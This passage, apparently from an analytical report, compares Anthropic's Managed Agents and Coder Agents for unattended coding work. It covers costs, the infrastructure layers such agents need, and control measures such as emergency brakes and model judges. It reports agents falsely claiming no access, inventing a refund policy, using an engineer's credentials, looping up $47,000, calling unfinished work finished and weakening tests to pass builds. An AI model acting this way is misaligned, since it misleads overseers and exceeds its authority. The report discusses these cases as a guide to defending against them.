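| Machines for the agent's commands | Covered by the runtime fee | $1,460 to $7,300 |
| Control-plane server and database | Covered by the runtime fee | Extra, and always running |

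A company whose programmers already use Coder pays much less extra to add the agent, because it already pays for the licence and the control plane, and its platform team already maintains templates that the agent can use. A company that installs Coder only to repair builds has to pay for all of this for that one use.

### How much engineers' time costs

Dora writes in *Claude Managed Agents Pricing and Beta Limits*, a post on the AI company WaveSpeed's blog, that maintaining a self-built agent system took about 0.4 of an engineer's time "just to keep it from falling over". Dora's team ran its own agent loop, sandboxes and error recovery.

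If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, that is $80,000, more than six times the token bill for the failed builds. Avoiding Anthropic's runtime fee would cover this only at a million session-hours a year, or about 114 agents running continuously.

Dora's figure is one team's estimate, and Coder's customers should need less time because Coder writes and supports the harness. They still have to maintain the templates, upgrade the control plane and find out why a workspace didn't start. At the same salary, half a day a week would cost $20,000 a year.

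Managed Agents also takes some staff time, because a developer has to write and maintain the program that starts the sessions. Anthropic quotes Sentry as saying that the service "eliminated the ongoing operational overhead" of maintaining its own agent infrastructure, but Sentry still spent weeks building its integration.

With either product, reviewing the fixes could cost more than any of this. If a programmer spends ten minutes on each pull request, reviewing forty a day takes nearly seven hours.

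### Why Every stopped running its own agents

Every, a software and media company, spent months running agents itself before it moved to Managed Agents. It had given employees personal assistants in Slack called Plus One, built on the open-source harness OpenClaw. When it launched Plus One, Every already considered "the hosting, the integrations, the skills, and the ongoing care" the hard part of AI agents.

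In May, Every's chief operating officer, Brandon Gell, and head of platform, Willie Williams, described what had gone wrong with its agents. Some wrongly reported that they had no access to connected apps, or answered requests with only "Terminated". OpenClaw's frequent updates fixed some faults and introduced others. Employees had to repair their own agents, which suited those who enjoyed tinkering but not their colleagues.

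The company Every finished moving its agents to Anthropic's infrastructure in October. ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026), an AI-written summary of Every's own article, reports that the company had been running dozens of agents on rented virtual machines. Engineers had to watch them constantly, fix crashes by hand and log agents back in when their access tokens expired. Conversations also reset every day, and the agents' memory systems overlapped.

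Anthropic now runs the agent loop and stores the agent's memory and state, so Every's small team can work on how the agent behaves in Slack. Every deleted more than 86,000 lines of code during the change, according to ClawBeat's *Why We Replaced Personal Agents With One for the Whole Company* (2026), another AI-written summary. But Every still had to build a layer that helps the agent follow several Slack threads, keep unrelated requests apart and stay out of conversations it hasn't been invited to.

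In return, Every gave up some of the flexibility of an open-source harness and became more dependent on Anthropic. Every also replaced the personal assistants with one agent for the whole company, so employees lost assistants that could learn their preferences and develop a personality.

Every switched from personal agents to a shared one at the same time as it moved to Anthropic's hosting, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the hosting. One shared agent is easier to maintain than dozens of personal ones wherever it runs. Gell and Williams had themselves written that agents need maintenance "even with a stable harness". ClawBeat's summaries also don't include costs or working hours from before and after the move.

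The case is stronger evidence against running an experimental harness without dedicated staff than against Coder Agents. Coder supports its agent and runs it centrally, so programmers don't each have to maintain their own. But a Coder customer would still face some of the same problems, such as expired logins and failed machines.

### Anthropic's advice, and customers who chose differently

When Anthropic announced self-hosted environments for Claude Code, it recommended its hosted service to most companies. It expects companies that self-host to have a platform or developer-productivity team that builds and maintains the image runners start from, updates the runners, and operates the orchestrator if the company uses one.

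Anthropic stands to gain from this advice because it sells the hosted service, and customers who rely on that service are harder for a rival such as Coder to win. But these self-hosting customers still pay Anthropic for a Team or Enterprise plan, so it has less reason to exaggerate the work involved than if it were losing their business. Dora's estimate and Every's experience also support the basic point about staffing.

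Some customers still prefer to host the agent's work themselves. In the same announcement, Anthropic quotes George Jacob, a senior engineering manager whose company uses Claude Code's self-hosted environments. Jacob's reasons were that Claude could fit into the company's existing development process and the company could keep its own security and operational controls. Jacob also valued computing capacity that scales with demand, but gave no cost or staffing figures.

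Coder reports in its AWS Marketplace listing that a two-person team at Dropbox moved 1,000 developers to Coder's platform in four months and that Dropbox cut its cloud costs by 30%. If both people worked on it full-time, the move took eight person-months. These figures are for development environments used by people, not for Coder Agents. Coder chose this example to sell its product, and the listing doesn't include the number of people who have maintained the platform since.

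## What else do commentators say unattended agents need?

People who look after unattended agents spend much of their time on problems that a better model or a stricter sandbox wouldn't solve, such as restarting a crashed run or finding out who authorised a change. In 2026, engineers, software companies and researchers published many lists of what else these agents need. The lists overlap a good deal, and many of the people and companies behind them sell something on the list.

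### Who wrote the lists

AI Central's newsletter article *Building Around the Builders* discusses Claude Code's routines and Coder Agents together. A programmer at a terminal used to decide when an agent ran and watch what it did. AI Central argues that without that person, a company needs one layer of software to start runs and another to govern them. It credits Anthropic with the first and Coder with the second.

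The article wrongly says the two products launched on the same day, when they launched three weeks apart. It also divides the products too sharply, because auto mode governs what Claude does, and Coder's API lets other programs start runs.

Other lists go into more detail:

- Anthropic, which sells Managed Agents, named six problems in June: hosting, session history, files, isolation, credentials and observability, which is the ability to see what an agent did.
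- Red Hat's *Why your AI agent framework isn't enough* counts seven missing capabilities. Red Hat sells platforms for running business software.
- Şahin, in *How to Build a Background Coding Agent*, also counts seven layers and calls the sandbox the smallest. Şahin works for Upstash, which sells hosted data services.
- Khare, in *Building an Internal Platform for AI Agents*, starts a seven-layer list with a decision about which jobs an agent may attempt at all. Khare is an engineer who studied the agents that Stripe, Ramp and Spotify built for themselves.
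- Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, describes three "walls": limited context, no memory between sessions, and models that judge their own work too kindly. Osmani is an engineer who also writes about design patterns for Google's agent platform.
- arm1end, in *Why we do not trust autonomous agents yet*, lists six missing pieces, including a way to stop an agent as well as watch it. The author is a blogger who once built a monitoring system for an airport.

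Daksh Trehan, a commentator quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces MCP Tunnels for Private Agent Access to Internal Systems*, says the main bottleneck is the compliance team rather than missing software, because approving a sandbox can take weeks.

Apart from the sandbox, most of what these lists contain falls into seven layers.

### Durable state and identity

Osmani gives the example of an agent that works through 200 documents in four hours and hits an error on document 201. If nothing has saved its progress, it has to start again. Durable execution avoids this by saving each finished step outside the agent's process. Anthropic's session log and Coder's chat database save the agent's conversation this way. Easygoing Nerd's *Building AI Agents That Survive Production* names Temporal and Restate as existing products that provide durable execution for software in general.

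Restarting can also do harm. Red Hat describes an agent that created 43 duplicate support tickets in one night. Repeating a step that already succeeded is a common cause of duplicates. In ordinary software, an engineer can decide beforehand which steps are safe to repeat. This is harder with agents because, as Green Abstracts' *The durable execution stack for agents* points out, their workflows aren't deterministic, so an agent may do something different the second time. If the agent that repairs the nightly build crashes just after opening its pull request, it could open another when it restarts, so the team's script should first check for an existing one.

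That same night, Red Hat's agent charged $4,000 to the wrong billing account. Red Hat's *Why good AI agents fail in production* attributes the error to credentials that gave the agent access to every account in the system rather than only the right one.

Smith (2026), in *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials*, describes a less dramatic case from a customer of HYPR, an identity-software company. An engineer was doing design work with an agent on a laptop already signed in to Amazon's cloud. The agent needed details of the company's systems there, so it used the engineer's login. Amazon's records would normally attribute the agent's requests to the engineer.

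An agent identity is a separate login with its own permissions. AAIF, a Linux Foundation project for agent software, says some agents have their own role, like an employee, while others act for one person with that person's permissions.

Khare would keep separate identities for the person who asked for the work, the run, the sandbox process, and the account that releases software. In the failed-build case, the sandbox would get a short-lived token for one repository, and only the release account could deploy the fix to production.

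Coder's service accounts are close to the employee pattern, while a Claude Code scheduled task runs under its creator's identity. HYPR, Microsoft and Google sell products for managing agents' identities.

### Gateways and policy

A gateway is a server that an agent's requests to models or tools must pass through. It gives a company one place to hold keys, record requests and change suppliers. Suppliers can suddenly cut off a customer's access to models, as OpenAI did to the coding tool Cursor after SpaceX bought it, according to The Next Web. A company that sends all its requests through a gateway could switch its agents to another supplier there, if it had already tested the replacement.

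Coder includes a model gateway. InfoQ names TrueFoundry and Fiddler as other products that work with many models. Palo Alto Networks' *What It Takes to Secure Claude Cowork Across the AI Enterprise* describes a gateway that also searches requests for sensitive data, such as client names. Anthropic can add credentials to outgoing requests and reach private tools through a tunnel, but Managed Agents doesn't offer competitors' models.

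A gateway can control only the traffic that goes through it. If the sandbox's network rules are loose, a shell command can contact an outside service directly.

Policy means rules about what an agent may do, enforced by something other than the model. Many teams only write down rules such as "never touch production", which the model can fail to follow. According to the software consultancy VirtusLab, just 4.4% of the security rules in public CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions for Claude Code, are backed by a technical control.

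Red Hat's agent, which had no such control, also invented a refund policy, and the company had to honour a $280 return. A program that checked the agent's answer against the company's actual policy before it went out might have caught the mistake.

Khare suggests sorting jobs by risk. A small, reversible change with good tests might merge automatically, while a change to billing or security would need a named reviewer. In September, GitHub began letting companies decide which commands, file operations and network addresses its Copilot agent may use, and employees can't override those decisions. Anthropic's permission policies and auto mode are similar controls, as are Coder's limits on tools and templates.

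### Monitoring, evaluation and spending limits

Nobody noticed the $4,000 charge until someone reviewed the invoice the following Monday. Monitoring should shorten that delay. The usual method is a trace, a timed record of every model call and tool call, with alerts for unusual patterns. Khare advises against storing full prompts and command output in traces by default, because they can contain passwords or customer data. According to arm1end, many monitoring tools are designed for short runs that end cleanly and lose data when a long run crashes.

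Anthropic and Coder both record what an agent did, but the customer has to decide what counts as unusual and who should get the alert.

Even a complete record doesn't show whether the work is good. Osmani warns that models too often answer yes when asked whether they have finished. Spotify has a separate model judge each proposed change before a person sees it. Khare reports that it rejected about a quarter of the changes, and that the agent then corrected course in about half of those runs. The judge didn't replace ordinary tests, and in one migration with 240 pull requests, the owners of repositories without tests had to check the changes by hand.

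Managed Agents can grade an agent's work against a rubric, but Anthropic describes this as the agent grading its own work, which Osmani warns against. Coder's customers rely on their own tests and reviewers.

The best argument for spending limits is an incident that arm1end retells from a published post-mortem. In November 2025, four agents were doing market research when two of them, one analysing material and the other verifying it, began triggering each other in a loop that lasted 11 days. They ran up $47,000 in model charges and produced nothing usable. The team could see the agents running but had nothing in place to block the next call.

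Managed Agents offers a cap on each session, which would end a loop within one session but not a chain of new sessions. For example, the repair agent might push a bad fix, the build server would test the branch, and the failed test would start another agent. Every session could stay under its cap while the total kept growing. Coder's monthly budget would eventually stop this, but a counter in the build server's script would stop it much sooner. Stripe sets a similar limit, giving each of its agents at most two full runs of the shared test system.

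### Who supplies each layer

| Layer | Failure it answers | Anthropic | Coder | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable state and retries | Lost progress; 43 duplicate tickets | Session log in Managed Agents | Chat history; retries after some errors | Temporal, Restate |
| Agent identity | $4,000 charged to the wrong account | Partly; the customer supplies the login | Service accounts | HYPR, Microsoft, Google |
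| Gateway | A supplier withdraws its models | Partly; for credentials and private tools | AI Gateway | Palo Alto Networks, TrueFoundry, Fiddler |
| Policy and approval | An invented refund policy | Permission policies, auto mode | Tool and template limits | GitHub, for Copilot |
| Monitoring | A wrong charge unnoticed until Monday | Session timeline and export | Chat and gateway records | Google, for its own platform |
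| Evaluation of results | Unfinished work reported as finished | Rubrics in Managed Agents | The customer's own tests | Spotify built its own judge |
| Spending limits | A $47,000 loop | Cap on each session | Monthly budget for each user | Palo Alto Networks |

Vendors sell at least a partial product for every layer, but each company has to define for itself what counts as a safe and correct change. Khare recommends buying the sandbox, the harness and the monitoring software, and writing the risk rules, access policies and tests in-house. A team using an agent to repair builds, for example, would have to decide whether the agent may ever edit a test.

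### Coder's "AI Operating Layer"

Coder calls much of this list the "AI Operating Layer". In September it described this layer as shared infrastructure for setting the location, access, models and oversight of all a company's AI tools. Coder's white paper *The AI Operating Layer* sets five requirements: contain the data, scope the access, govern the models, audit everything and control the spend. None of them covers whether a run survives a crash or whether the fix works.

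Coder's president, Josh Epstein, went further at an Amazon conference on December 4, saying that the layer below the models and tools is "the only place you can govern", according to EconoTimes' *Coder Says Coding Agents Are Moving Faster Than Enterprise Oversight*. This is too strong, because a branch protection rule on GitHub can stop an agent from merging its own fix, whoever runs the infrastructure underneath.

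Epstein also described a bank whose human security and product reviewers couldn't keep up with the code agents produced. The bank could use Coder's layer to see which agent wrote each change, but it would still need reviewers or better automatic tests.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

When Coder launched the beta in May, it said its research showed that 70% of companies were deploying agents on infrastructure "never designed to support them", a figure AI Central repeated. The figure comes from Coder's *What 100 Engineering Teams Revealed About AI Maturity* (2026), which covers 100 organisations that completed Coder's AI Maturity Self-Assessment.

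The 100 organisations volunteered after Coder (2026) announced the assessment in January as a free online tool and encouraged engineering leaders to take it. People who volunteer for an AI maturity assessment are probably more interested in the subject than most, so their answers can't represent companies in general.

Coder's claim also didn't match its question. It asked how standardised organisations' development environments were, then described 70% of respondents as running agents on infrastructure never designed for them. A company can have unstandardised development environments and still run its agents on a server built for them.

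The 70% figure also conflicts with Coder's statement in the same report that 61% of respondents were running agents of any kind. At most 61% could therefore have been running them on unsuitable infrastructure. The 70% probably includes every organisation with poorly standardised environments, even some with no agents.

The survey also provides little evidence about unattended work, because nearly 80% of respondents were still using code completion or local agents that a person directs. At most, it supports the claim that many organisations interested in AI hadn't standardised their programmers' environments, a problem Coder sells software to fix.

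### Nadella's emergency brake

In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued more broadly in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should assume any model is compromised and contain it from the start. He compared a model to an employee with access to important systems, who may be honest and still make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. Companies therefore limit such an employee's access and keep records. Nadella wants the same for models, with the controls outside the model, where it can't change them.

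*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Nadella's seven principles. The emergency brake means that somebody with the authority to stop a model can do so at any moment, even halfway through a job. Nadella also says that no model should check its own work, and that every meaningful action should leave a record that nobody can alter.

Microsoft would profit if companies followed this advice. Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says AI agents should be treated like employees* (2026) describes Agent 365, a set of Microsoft tools including one for identity and one for labelling the data agents create. But the advice doesn't depend on those tools, and a company could apply it to Claude or to Coder's agent.

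A team can interrupt an agent in both Managed Agents and Coder Agents, but a command or workspace can keep running afterward. To stop the agent completely, the team may also need to shut down the machine and revoke the agent's git token.

An overnight job needs automatic limits as well as a stop button, because a stop button only works if somebody knows to press it. In the $47,000 loop, people could have shut the agents down on any of the 11 days, but nobody realised they should.

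Nadella encourages companies to have models test each other, but warns that this can leave one opaque model monitoring another. Auto mode is open to this objection because one Anthropic model judges what another is about to do. A company can predict the effect of a rule on its git server more reliably than it can predict that model's judgement.

### Do older tools already do this work?

Much of this is old, as Nadella says, pointing to a security principle from the 1970s. *AI Agents Need Operating Systems, Not Just Better Models*, a preprint, argues that teams building agents are relearning what operating-systems and distributed-systems researchers worked out decades ago. Neely (2026) makes the same point about management in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*. A bank doesn't let a brilliant analyst sign for the treasury account, because being able to do a job doesn't give someone the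 authority to do it.

A sceptic could conclude that queues, job schedulers, access control and code review already give companies what they need. Osmani's essay offers some support, though it is about the difficulty of long runs. A short script that picks a task, calls the agent, runs the tests and records the result can keep an agent working for hours. Anthropic has described running Claude on scientific work for days with git and an ordinary cluster job scheduler.

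The nightly build is a fair test. Suppose the team has only its build server, GitHub and a coding agent that a script can start:

- The build server queues the job, ends it after an hour, and starts it again if the machine fails. Repeating a 15-minute repair from the beginning would waste about a dollar of tokens.
- A service account with access to one repository gives the agent an identity.
- Branch protection stops the agent from merging its own change.
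- The test suite checks the fix, a programmer reviews it, and the build server keeps the log.

That covers most of the table but leaves a few gaps. For example, the agent might make the build pass by weakening a test, which access control won't prevent if the agent is allowed to edit the file. Khare says the build system should compare the changed files with the ones the task allows. If the comparison itself fails, the system should reject the change.

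A job scheduler also cannot recognise instructions planted in the log. Khare recommends treating an agent's pull request like one from a stranger and running its tests without passwords or write access. The one-hour limit does not restrict spending, so the team also needs a spending cap from the model's provider or a gateway.

These are small additions to tools the team already has, so the sceptic is mostly right about a single nightly job. A team running one doesn't need to buy an operating layer first.

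The case is weaker for a company with hundreds of agents. Khare agrees that issues, protected branches and a merge queue can be enough for a few tasks, but says that GitHub isn't a complete scheduler. With many agents, two may edit the same file, or a fix may go out of date while it waits for tests. When the test machines are full, something has to decide which job runs next.

Unattended agents strain code review the most. Spotify reported 76% more pull requests needing review by June. Stripe was merging more than 1,300 agent-written pull requests a week in February, and according to Ona, which sells background coding agents, people reviewed all of them. At ten minutes each, those reviews would take about 217 hours a week, the full working time of more than five people. A judge like Spotify's saves some of that time by rejecting weak changes before a programmer opens them.
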